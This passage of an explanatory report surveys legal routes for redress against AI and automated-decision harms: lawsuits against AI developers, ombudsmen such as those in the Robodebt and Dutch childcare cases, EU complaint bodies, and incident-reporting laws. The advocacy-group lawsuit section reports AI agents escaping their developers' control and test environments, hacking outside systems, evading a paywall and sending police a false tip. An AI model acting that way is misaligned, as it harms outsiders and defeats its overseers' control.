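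The victims' families have sued in California as well. OpenAI has asked the court there to dismiss dozens of their claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where most of the witnesses and records are. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says the province sued in the United States because that is where OpenAI decided not to call the police.

### The advocacy groups' suit against five developers

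On 12 November 2026 four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. The groups are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lawyer, Matthew Platkin, was until recently New Jersey's attorney general.

The complaint relies on California's unfair competition law, which forbids "unlawful" business practices and so lets a plaintiff borrow violations of other laws. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the practices that the groups call unlawful:

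- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The hacking claim is the most conventional because hacking is already a crime. But computer-crime laws generally require a person to have acted knowingly, and the companies can say that nobody told the agents to break in. No statute bars companies from building a superintelligent machine, so the groups argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance.

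Platkin LLP cites several incidents from 2026. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped in July and hacked an outside platform, and the company took days to notice. One of its agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, and another got into an Australian government health database. A model made by Anthropic sent the police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved murder, and one got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. The complaint says developers were investigating thousands of such events. Florida's motion adds an attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes code.

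These incidents range from minor, such as reading vote counts without paying, to serious, such as hundreds of agents attacking a company for days. The examples come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so to get an order against Google, Meta and SpaceX, the groups will need evidence about those companies' own systems.

As evidence of the larger danger, the groups quote the companies' leaders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. In a November filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such statements are useful evidence because they go against the companies' own interest, but a forecast about AI in general does not prove that a particular model is dangerous.

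Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters.

### Do the groups have the right to sue?

Until 2004, anyone could sue under California's unfair competition law on behalf of the public. Some lawyers abused this by sending small businesses, such as car repair shops, demands for money over trivial violations. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have "lost money or property" because of the practice being challenged. The attorney general and certain local officials can still sue without having suffered such a loss.

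An advocacy group has no purchase from an AI developer to claim as a loss, so it relies on what it spent responding to the developer's conduct. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time opposing an insurer's policy of penalising doctors who sent patients outside its network. The California Supreme Court held unanimously that this was a loss of money or property, because the association had taken the time from other work. Time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count.

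All four groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that the companies' models threaten (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). This should be easier to show for Heat Initiative, which campaigns on children's safety online, than for the Alliance for Secure AI, which exists to work on AI risk. The companies can say that a group doing the work it was set up to do hasn't diverted anything.

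A federal court would probably dismiss the case for lack of standing. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court gave standing to a fair-housing group because a landlord's lies to Black applicants had undermined its counselling service. But in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Court unanimously denied standing to medical groups that had spent money on studies and petitions against an abortion pill, saying an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". The four AI groups look more like the medical groups than the fair-housing group.

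The companies would gain little if they found a way to move the case to federal court and the judge there decided that the groups lacked standing. The judge would have to send the case back to San Francisco, where California's rule applies.

### Can a court stop a danger before anyone is hurt?

California's law allows an injunction against a company that "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so a judge can act before anyone is injured. Advocacy groups still have to persuade the judge that the danger is real enough.

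In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), residents of an Illinois village wanted to close a toxic chemical landfill above an abandoned coal mine. The landfill had a permit from the state's environmental agency and had not yet poisoned anyone. Experts testified that the ground would sink and that the chemicals might leak, react and explode. The Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to close the site and dig up the waste because harm was highly probable. Justice Howard Ryan added that a court should accept a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is severe.

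Ryan's principle is the best legal argument the AI groups have, but if applied literally, it could let a tiny chance of an enormous disaster justify stopping almost anything. In 2008 two men sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. A federal appeal court ruled against them in 2010, holding that a speculative fear of future harm did not give them standing. It also noted that the US government did not control the collider, so an order against the government would not have helped.

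The AI groups have much better evidence than the men who feared a collider would create a black hole. Physicists had studied the collider and found no danger, whereas the heads of several AI companies say their own technology might destroy civilisation. But the problem of control remains, because an injunction would not bind developers outside the suit, including those in China.

Suppose a year of training by the five companies carries the same risk as the model in the earlier insurance example, with an expected harm of $10 billion. An order that removed all of that risk would be worth $10 billion. If other developers did most of the same work in the meantime, the order might remove only a tenth of the risk and be worth $1 billion, which is probably less than the cost of stopping the companies for a year. If the chance of the harm were one in 100 instead of one in 1,000, removing a tenth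 of the risk would be worth $10 billion, and if it were one in ten, $100 billion. Whether the order is worth its cost therefore depends almost entirely on a probability that experts disagree about.

California judges can also decline to issue an injunction that would require them to regulate an industry. The companies could argue that officials are already acting, since the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in October, according to Bot Mutiny. That demand does not make anyone safer, but a judge who wants to avoid the case could cite it.

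The groups have a better chance of winning a narrower order. Agents have already broken out of test environments and attacked outsiders, so a judge would not need to predict anything to require, for example, that an independent inspector approve the isolation of these environments before a company runs agents in them. Under such an order, the companies could still build more powerful models, which is what the groups most want to stop.

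Courts have found it easier to halt a technology when a law requires someone to study its risks first. In 1984 a federal judge blocked what would have been the first approved outdoor test of genetically engineered bacteria, which scientists had designed to protect potato plants from frost. He ruled that the government had approved the test without the proper assessment of environmental effects that federal law required, though he did not find the bacteria dangerous. An appeal court agreed the next year. The test went ahead in 1987, after the government had done the assessment. No general federal law requires a similar study before a company trains an AI model.

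### Can communities influence an attorney general?

An attorney general decides whether to sue, what to ask for and when to settle. The people harmed are not parties to the case. If they ask to join it, judges often refuse, presuming that the state already represents them.

People harmed also have less say over a settlement in these suits than members of a class action, who can object to it or, in a damages class, usually opt out. The judge approved Meta's agreement with the states a day after the company announced it. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, told Jackson it would have preferred the trial to continue so that the public could hear more about what Meta knew.

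People harmed also do not decide how the state spends the money. In 1998 the big tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, and most states have since spent only a small part of it on preventing smoking. The states learned from this and required that at least 85 per cent of a $26 billion opioid settlement go towards treating and preventing addiction. Meta says its payments can go towards children's online safety "among other state priorities", which gives states wide discretion. British Columbia has promised to spend any proceeds on Tumbler Ridge, and its lawyers are in close contact with the families' law firm.

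Elected officials also tend to pick causes that voters already care about, and children and school shootings attract more attention than tenants with low screening scores. But in July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts won $2.5 million from Earnest, a student loan company, over AI lending software that allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest also had to set up a system for testing its models for bias. Rejected borrowers could hardly have brought that case themselves, because they could not see anyone else's scores.

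A community can improve its chances by collecting complaints that show a pattern, or by approaching a city or county lawyer if the attorney general isn't interested. Its members can also continue their own lawsuits. The Meta settlement ended the states' claims but not those of families and school districts, who can still go to trial and make public the evidence that the states agreed not to pursue.

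## Ombudsmen and complaint bodies

Someone who cannot afford a lawyer or persuade an attorney general to act may still be able to complain to an ombudsman. Sweden's parliament appointed the first one in 1809 to watch over judges and officials, and many countries have since copied the idea. Complaining is usually free, and the ombudsman's staff collect the evidence. If an ombudsman could demand a software company's records, a rejected job applicant would not have to fight for them herself.

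How much an ombudsman or complaint body can do depends on who may complain, whether it can investigate without a complaint, what information it can access and whether its decisions are binding. The table compares seven such bodies. Two belong to the World Bank: the Inspection Panel, and the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), which covers the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the Bank's arm for lending to private companies. The market surveillance authorities are the regulators that enforce the EU's AI Act.

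| Body | Who may complain | Can investigate without a complaint? | What it can see | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Financial Ombudsman Service | Customers of financial firms | No | Records it demands from the firm | Yes, up to a limit |
| UK Parliamentary Ombudsman | People harmed by a government body, through an MP | No | Records it demands from officials | No |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman, Australia | Anyone | Yes | Records it demands from officials | No |
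| World Bank Inspection Panel | Two or more people affected by a project | Only if the Bank's directors ask | The Bank's files and staff | No |
| CAO | Anyone affected by an IFC project | Yes | The IFC's files and staff | No |
| EU social media dispute bodies | Users and organisations | No | What the platform sends | No |
| EU market surveillance authorities | Anyone | Yes | Documents, data and sometimes source code | Yes, if they choose to act |

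### Binding decisions and recommendations

Suppose a British bank freezes a customer's account because its fraud software has flagged her. She must complain to the bank first. If it rejects her complaint or takes more than eight weeks, she can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what is fair and reasonable in her case. If she accepts the decision, the bank has to obey it and can be made to pay up to £445,000, the limit for complaints made in the year from April 2025. If she rejects the decision, she can still sue. The bank also pays a fee of about £650 for most cases, even if it wins.

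A customer whose bank account is frozen by software does not need to know how the software works, because an ombudsman can ask whether the freeze was fair to her. But the bank can unfreeze her account without changing the software.

Thousands of ombudsman decisions can together change an industry. British banks sold payment protection insurance with loans, often to people who could never have claimed on it. About two million customers took complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The financial regulator told banks to apply the ombudsman's reasoning to similar complaints, and the banks challenged this in court in 2011 and lost. By the end of 2019 they had paid customers about £38 billion.

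Most parliamentary ombudsmen can only recommend a remedy. In March 2024 the UK's Parliamentary Ombudsman found that the government had been too slow to tell women born in the 1950s that their state pension age was rising. He recommended paying each of them between £1,000 and £2,950, which could have cost £10.5 billion. That December the government apologised for the delay but refused to pay. Ministers usually follow an ombudsman's recommendations to avoid embarrassment in Parliament, but they are less likely to do so when the cost is that high.

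### Complaining about a development bank

In the early 1990s, villagers in India's Narmada valley resisted a dam that the World Bank was helping to fund. The Bank set up the Inspection Panel in 1993, partly in response. Two or more people who fear harm from a Bank project can ask the Panel, even before any harm happens, to check whether the Bank's staff followed its own policies, such as those on resettling families. The Panel reports to the Bank's directors, who decide what to do.

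In Uganda, villagers complained that men building a road funded by the World Bank had sexually abused girls. The Bank cancelled its funding in December 2015 and later tightened its rules for contractors.

The CAO had less success with a coal-fired power plant at Mundra, on India's west coast, for which the IFC had lent $450 million. Fishing communities complained in 2011 that the plant would ruin their catch. In 2013 the CAO found that the IFC had not properly considered the risks to them, but the IFC rejected much of the finding. The fishers then sued the IFC in Washington. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that the IFC was not completely immune from lawsuits, but lower courts later dismissed the case because most of the relevant conduct had taken place in India.

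An AI developer could set up a similar panel to hear complaints that it had broken its own published safety policy. The panel would protect people only as well as the policy did, and the company could rewrite the policy.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services demanded repayment of welfare benefits from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, used software to compare the income people had declared each fortnight with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, the department asked the person to explain online. If they did not reply, or only confirmed their employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.

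Australian benefits depend on what a person earned in each fortnight. Suppose a student works for the first half of the year and claims nothing, then loses her job and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. The benefit would fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above $100 in a fortnight. These figures are invented.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights working | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
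| Her actual earnings | $1,000 | $0 |
| Her earnings according to the software | $500 | $500 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due according to the software | – | $300 |
| Supposed overpayment | – | $200 |

She earned $13,000 in 26 fortnights, so the software treats her as earning $500 in each. That is $400 above the threshold, so it cuts her benefit by $200. Over 13 fortnights this comes to a debt of $2,600, and the 10 per cent penalty the department added brings it to $2,860, although she owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer when someone earns the same amount every fortnight, but people on benefits often have irregular work.

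The government had good reason to know this before the scheme started. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the findings of the later Royal Commission into the scheme, records that in 2014 just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had calculated by hand. That year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, warned that averaging might not comply with it. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging.

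Before Robodebt, staff checked about 20,000 files a year, contacting employers if necessary. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week. People had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months. These details come from the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

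People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which can overturn government decisions. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, ruled that averaging a person's income could not prove a debt and ordered the department to use real pay records. Other members made similar rulings. The department did not appeal. It corrected the debts of the people who had won but kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, so later claimants could not cite them.

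### The Ombudsman's investigation

Complaints had also reached the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who opened an investigation on his own initiative on 10 January 2017, according to his office's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023). When he asked for the government's legal advice, Social Services sent him a new opinion defending averaging but held back the 2014 warning. When he pressed for the warning, officials sent it but falsely claimed that the scheme had since changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission did not refer her to prosecutors because they could not have used her key admissions in a criminal court.

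The Ombudsman's office also made mistakes. It could have compelled officials to hand over documents and answer questions, but it relied on their cooperation. It did not get its own legal advice. Pearls and Irritations' *A watchdog without bark or bite* quotes an email in which an official wrote that the department had an opportunity to "effectively co-write" the report.

The report, published in April 2017, criticised technical faults but concluded that the system calculated debts accurately from the information available. Ministers cited it against their critics, including a Senate committee that in June 2017 recommended suspending the scheme. The investigation left people with false debts worse off than if there had been none. The Royal Commission concluded that the report had given Robodebt "a veneer of legitimacy", as The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been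 obvious* reported.

### How litigation ended the scheme

Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019. Government lawyers privately advised that averaging could not prove the debt. The department then recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. Deanna Amato also sued, and the department cut her debt to almost nothing. But it had already taken money from her tax refund, so her lawyers kept the case going by claiming interest on that money.

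In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's top legal adviser, confirmed that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone. Eight days later, with the government's consent, the court declared that the averaged figures could not show that Amato owed anything, according to barnoldlaw (2021).

Other recipients had started a class action, and in 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel debts of A$1.751 billion. It also paid A$112 million in compensation to settle the class action. More than half of the people compensated received less than A$300, and a quarter less than A$50, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

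For *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists* (2025), Fraser and Stardust interviewed 20 Australian lawyers, academics and campaigners and concluded that the threat of liability had succeeded where the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the Senate had failed. One consumer advocate still called litigation "the last stop". AUSPUBLAW's *Beyond 'quiet criticism'* (2023) explains that litigation could not have come first because a court has to wait for someone to bring a dispute, whereas the Ombudsman can start an investigation himself. If he had questioned the scheme's legality in April 2017, the government might have stopped it more than two years earlier.

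The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman and greater powers for the Ombudsman's staff when they visit a department. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important rulings and that a public body audit automated decisions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has since carried out the recommendations on how departments respond to the Ombudsman. But the Ombudsman already had enough power in 2017 to ask much harder questions, and legal changes don't ensure that an ombudsman will be willing to confront a minister.

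### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch ombudsman recognised an injustice in the childcare benefits system before the courts did. The tax authority pays these benefits in advance. If a parent had not paid all of her own share of the cost, or had made a mistake in the paperwork, the authority often demanded the whole year's benefit back. A parent who had received €10,000 and left €500 of her own share unpaid could therefore owe €10,000. From 2013 the authority also used software to choose which applications to check. Being a foreign national raised a parent's risk score, and the staff who reviewed high scores could not see what had caused them.

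In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families who had lost their benefits in one fraud investigation, and recommended an apology and compensation. The tax authority did not compensate them at the time, and the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, kept upholding demands for full repayment until October 2019.

Two members of parliament, journalists at *Trouw* and RTL, and a lawyer for some of the parents kept asking questions. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for using nationality data in a discriminatory way, but the fine only moved money from one part of the state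 to another.

The Australian Ombudsman reassured the public, while the Dutch one gave critics in parliament and the press evidence they could use. Neither could order the government to stop. The Dutch parents' experience also shows that lawsuits do not always work, because a court that accepts a harsh rule will keep enforcing it.

### Dispute bodies for social media

Social media companies use AI on a huge scale to find and remove posts and suspend accounts. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a right to appeal to the company and then to an independent dispute body approved by a national regulator. Appeals to these bodies are free or nearly free for users, and the company pays most of the cost. Thomas Hughes, who runs one of the bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, counts nine of them in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (2026).

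In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes and could accept about half. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions, which took 65 days on average. In 7,378 of them the platform had not sent the post in question, so the Centre ruled for the user by default. It examined the remaining 2,907 and disagreed with the platform in 1,714, or 59 per cent. In disputes over suspended accounts, it examined the evidence in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible cases, or less than 3 per cent.

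User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of its completed cases. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work for User Rights, also reports that when the body needed to see restricted content to settle a dispute, it decided 66 per cent of cases without the necessary information, nearly always in the user's favour. The 84.4 per cent therefore partly reflects companies' failure to cooperate. Appeals Centre Europe's 59 per cent is better evidence of mistakes, but people are more likely to complain when they have a strong case, so the error rate for all moderation is probably much lower.

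Companies must deal with these bodies in good faith but do not have to follow their decisions. The final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90 per cent of TikTok cases but about 13 per cent of Meta cases. Users got what they wanted in 69 per cent of TikTok cases and fewer than 7 per cent of Meta cases. The same law applies to both companies, so how useful a complaint is depends mostly on which company it is against.

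The companies' own appeal systems correct far more decisions. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions this way and that companies reversed about 30 per cent, or nearly 50 million. An automated first decision followed by a quick appeal may be adequate for a deleted photograph, but a decision about someone's income should be made carefully the first time.

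Outside bodies can also find patterns that one user would miss. Three organisations sent Appeals Centre Europe more than 1,000 disputes about posts that platforms had refused to remove, and the Centre disagreed with the platforms in 68 per cent of the cases it reviewed. In April 2026 it passed its findings to the European board of regulators. The European Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover, so this evidence could eventually cost a company more than any individual ruling. Hughes says that most of the posts the Centre found in violation are still online.

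### Complaints under the AI Act

Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach, without having to show that the system harmed them. The authority can fine a company and order it to correct or withdraw an AI system. But the Act says only that complaints "shall be taken into account", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*. It gives complainants no rights comparable to those under the EU's data protection law, which requires the regulator to tell a complainant the outcome and lets her go to court if she hears nothing for three months.

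People harmed by AI also have to work out where to complain. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes an online form for systems that the European Commission's AI Office supervises. These include AI inside the largest platforms and, with some exceptions, systems whose developer also built the underlying model. A complaint about ChatGPT would therefore normally go to the AI Office, while one about a bank's credit-scoring software would go to a national authority. Complainants must give their names, which may deter someone complaining about their employer.

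Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that this right applies even when a person made the final decision, so a company could not avoid it by having staff review the software's recommendations, as Uber tried to do under data protection law. A rejected applicant could use the explanation in a discrimination claim.

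Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions and, in some countries, ombudsmen, can use Article 77 to obtain the documents that the Act requires companies to keep about high-risk systems. If the documents don't show whether a system discriminates, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to test it. These powers would overcome much of the secrecy that defeats individual claimants.

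Most of those documents do not have to exist yet, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A company could also argue that the right to an explanation does not apply yet, since it covers only high-risk systems. *AI Omnibus* (2026), by the European civil-liberties group ECNL, says the amendments weaken protections for fundamental rights but acknowledges that legislators rejected some of the most dangerous proposals.

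### Proposals for an AI ombudsman

*Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) divides the search for a remedy into four steps: starting a complaint, choosing where to take it, collecting evidence and responding to the decision. An AI ombudsman could help people with all four, especially those who do not know which regulator is responsible. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, urged the UK government to consider creating one. It argued that regulators would also learn from complaints which harms were occurring.

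No country appears to have a general AI ombudsman yet. The Dutch data protection authority set up a unit for algorithms in 2023, after the benefits scandal, but the unit's main job is to coordinate supervision and warn of risks, not to settle individual complaints.

Companies have reasonable objections to an ombudsman with binding powers. Banks complain that a "fair and reasonable" test makes it hard to know in advance what the law requires. If the company pays a fee even when it wins, claims firms also have an incentive to send weak complaints in bulk. Since April 2025, the Financial Ombudsman Service has charged those firms for many of their cases. These problems seem manageable and are small compared with the benefit of a service that people can use without a lawyer.

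It is harder to stop a company from settling complaints one by one and changing nothing, as Robodebt's administrators did with the tribunal's rulings. Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects 5,000 people and 50 of them complain. At a fee of £650 per complaint, the company would owe £32,500, and it might rather pay that and reconsider 50 applications than rebuild the software. The other 4,950 people would get nothing. An AI ombudsman would therefore need the power to order a company to recheck every decision of the same kind, or to refer the case to someone who can order this.

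In Finland in 2015, the lender Svea Ekonomi refused a man credit for building materials he wanted to buy online. Its software had scored him by his age, sex, first language and place of residence, and he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. He complained to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who took the case to a tribunal. In 2018 the tribunal prohibited the lender from scoring any applicant in this way and threatened it with a €100,000 fine.

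## The right to report an incident and demand a response

An ombudsman usually starts from one person's complaint, while a safety regulator collects reports from many people and looks for a pattern. One driver whose car stalls at a junction may have been unlucky, but 400 reports of one model stalling suggest a defect, and the regulator can then press the manufacturer to fix every car of that model.

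People who report an incident may have up to three rights. A right to file lets them submit a report to an official. A right to publication lets journalists, lawyers and other customers read the report. A right to an answer requires the agency to decide by a fixed date whether it will act, and to give reasons. American product-safety law has offered all three at various times, but seldom together. The new AI laws mostly offer only a right to file, and some do not offer even that to the people harmed.

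### Cars

Anyone can complain about a car to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. It publishes the complaints without the complainants' names, but it does not have to reply. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that one employee initially screened about 330 complaints a day and forwarded roughly one in ten.

For years, drivers complained about General Motors cars that lost power on the road. A faulty ignition switch could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. NHTSA considered investigating the airbags in 2007 and 2010 but decided against it both times. GM recalled the cars in 2014, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

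A defect petition is harder to ignore. Under the U.S. Code's *Petitions by interested persons for standards and enforcement* (2009), any interested person can ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to decide whether a car has a defect that requires a recall. The petition must set out supporting facts. NHTSA has 120 days to grant or deny it, and must publish its reasons if it denies the petition.

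In October 2009 the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, petitioned NHTSA about Jeeps whose fuel tanks sat behind the rear axle and could catch fire in rear-end collisions. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2010, long after the 120-day deadline. In 2013 it asked Chrysler to recall 2.7 million Jeeps, and the company agreed to recall about 1.6 million.

Most petitioners have less success. In November 2025 Kevin Clouse asked NHTSA to investigate the 2022 Tesla Model 3, saying that people inside could not easily find the mechanical door release in an emergency. The agency reviewed the complaints he had collected and those in its own databases, and denied his petition in 2026. Federal regulations let the agency consider its resources, priorities and chances of winning in court, so it can refuse a petition about a real danger. Petitioners are entitled to an answer, but they cannot challenge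 a refusal in court, because a federal appeal court held in *Center for Auto Safety v. Dole* (1988) that judges could not review one.

### Household products

In May 2021 a woman's PowerXL juicer "exploded" while she was making a smoothie, and a piece of metal cut her stomach. She reported it to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency responsible for most household goods. According to the Public Interest Network's *Safe at Home* (2024), 261 people complained about the juicer, and 47 of the complaints involved injuries. The company recalled the juicer in 2023.

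Congress told the Commission in 2008 to create a public database for such reports, which became SaferProducts.gov. The Commission normally sends a report to the manufacturer within five business days and publishes it ten business days later. The manufacturer can comment, and the Commission shows the comment next to the report unless the company asks it not to. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the company can also object that a report contains confidential or materially inaccurate information.

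Before the database, it was very hard to get the Commission to release reports that named a company, because the law required it to consult the manufacturer and take reasonable steps to ensure the information was accurate and fair. In 1980 the Supreme Court applied that rule even to accident reports on televisions that consumer groups had requested under freedom-of-information law. The Commission explained when it set up the database that consumers' reports are now exempt from the older rule. The rule still covers the hazard reports that companies must file about their own products, which usually stay confidential.

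The Consumer Product Safety Commission does not have to act on an incident report it publishes. It can order a recall only after a formal hearing, so it usually negotiates a voluntary one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018).

Consumers once had a stronger right. The U.S. *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) let any interested person petition the Consumer Product Safety Commission for a safety rule, and the Commission had to decide within 120 days. If it refused or missed the deadline, the petitioner had 60 days to sue. The judge did not have to defer to the Commission. If the petitioner proved that the product posed an unreasonable risk, and that the Commission's inaction exposed the petitioner or other consumers to it, the judge had to order the Commission to begin making a rule, but could not decide what the rule should say.

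According to the U.S. Code, Congress delayed the right to sue until October 1975 and repealed the whole petition section in August 1981, so the right to sue lasted less than six years. Congress was cutting back the Commission at the time and wanted it to rely more on voluntary industry standards. There was also a reasonable objection that petitions could lead an agency with a small staff to work on whatever petitioners cared about and neglect worse hazards. Companies could use the process too, and the Commission's first safety standard, for swimming pool slides, began with a petition from a trade association.

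People can still petition the Commission under general administrative law, but it has no fixed deadline to respond, and courts defer heavily to a refusal. Consumers can also challenge a safety rule in court, but only after the Commission has issued it. In 2013 parents and consumer groups asked for a rule on window blinds because the cords were strangling young children. The Commission took until October 2014 to grant the petition and until November 2022 to issue the rule. An appeal court struck the rule down the next year. The 1972 right might have saved the petitioners about a year at the start, but it would not have helped with the eight years of rule-making.

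### Medical devices

Medical device manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days when they learn that one of their devices may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. Hospitals must also report deaths, while patients and doctors may report voluntarily. The FDA receives more than two million reports a year and publishes them in a database called MAUDE, but a patient who reports a faulty device has no right to a decision about it.

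For years the FDA let some manufacturers send summaries of well-known problems to a database that the public could not see. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that the public database, MAUDE, showed 84 injuries or malfunctions from surgical staplers in 2016, while the hidden one held nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. A surgeon who checked MAUDE would have badly underestimated the risk. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the old reports.

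### Does publication change what companies do?

Published reports can put pressure on a company even when officials do nothing. The most studied case is the Toxics Release Inventory. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Eight months later, a leak from the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital. In 1986 Congress created the inventory with a law that made factories report their yearly releases of some 300 toxic chemicals and told the EPA to publish the figures, but did not limit the releases.

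James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the EPA released the first figures. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the 40 companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than other companies in their industries. Monsanto promised in 1988, as the first reports were coming in, to cut its toxic air emissions by 90 per cent within about four years.

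Reported releases fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999, partly because some factories no longer had to report. A factory that uses less than a certain amount of a chemical does not have to report it. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 pounds, and a factory uses 11,000 pounds of a solvent, of which 4,000 pounds escape into the air. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, about 3,600 pounds will still escape, but the factory can stop reporting. The inventory then shows a reduction of 4,000 pounds when the real one was about 400. Lori Bennear estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that this effect could explain up to 40 per cent of the decline in Massachusetts during the 1990s.

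Companies also changed how they estimated their releases, which the law did not require them to measure. The National Wildlife Federation contacted factories that had reported some of the largest early cuts. Its report, *Phantom Reductions* (1990), attributes much of those cuts to new estimating methods and reporting rules. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared companies' reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors, which did not always show the reductions that companies had claimed.

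Some of the real reductions had other causes, including stricter air-pollution law from 1990 and an EPA programme in which companies volunteered to cut 17 chemicals. The inventory probably did reduce pollution, but by much less than the headline figure.

*The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), by Bennear and Sheila Olmstead, offers clearer evidence from drinking water. From 1998, water suppliers had to report contaminants and violations to their customers each year, and the larger suppliers had to mail the report. The study compared suppliers of different sizes in Massachusetts and found that mailing the reports reduced violations by 30 to 44 per cent. Customers received a short report about their own tap water, whereas few people would look up a factory in a federal database.

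### Reporting AI incidents

Several laws now require AI developers to report serious incidents. The American laws cover frontier developers, which California defines as companies that train a model using more than 10^26 calculations.

| Scheme | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted | National market surveillance authority |
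| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois's frontier AI law | Frontier developers | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
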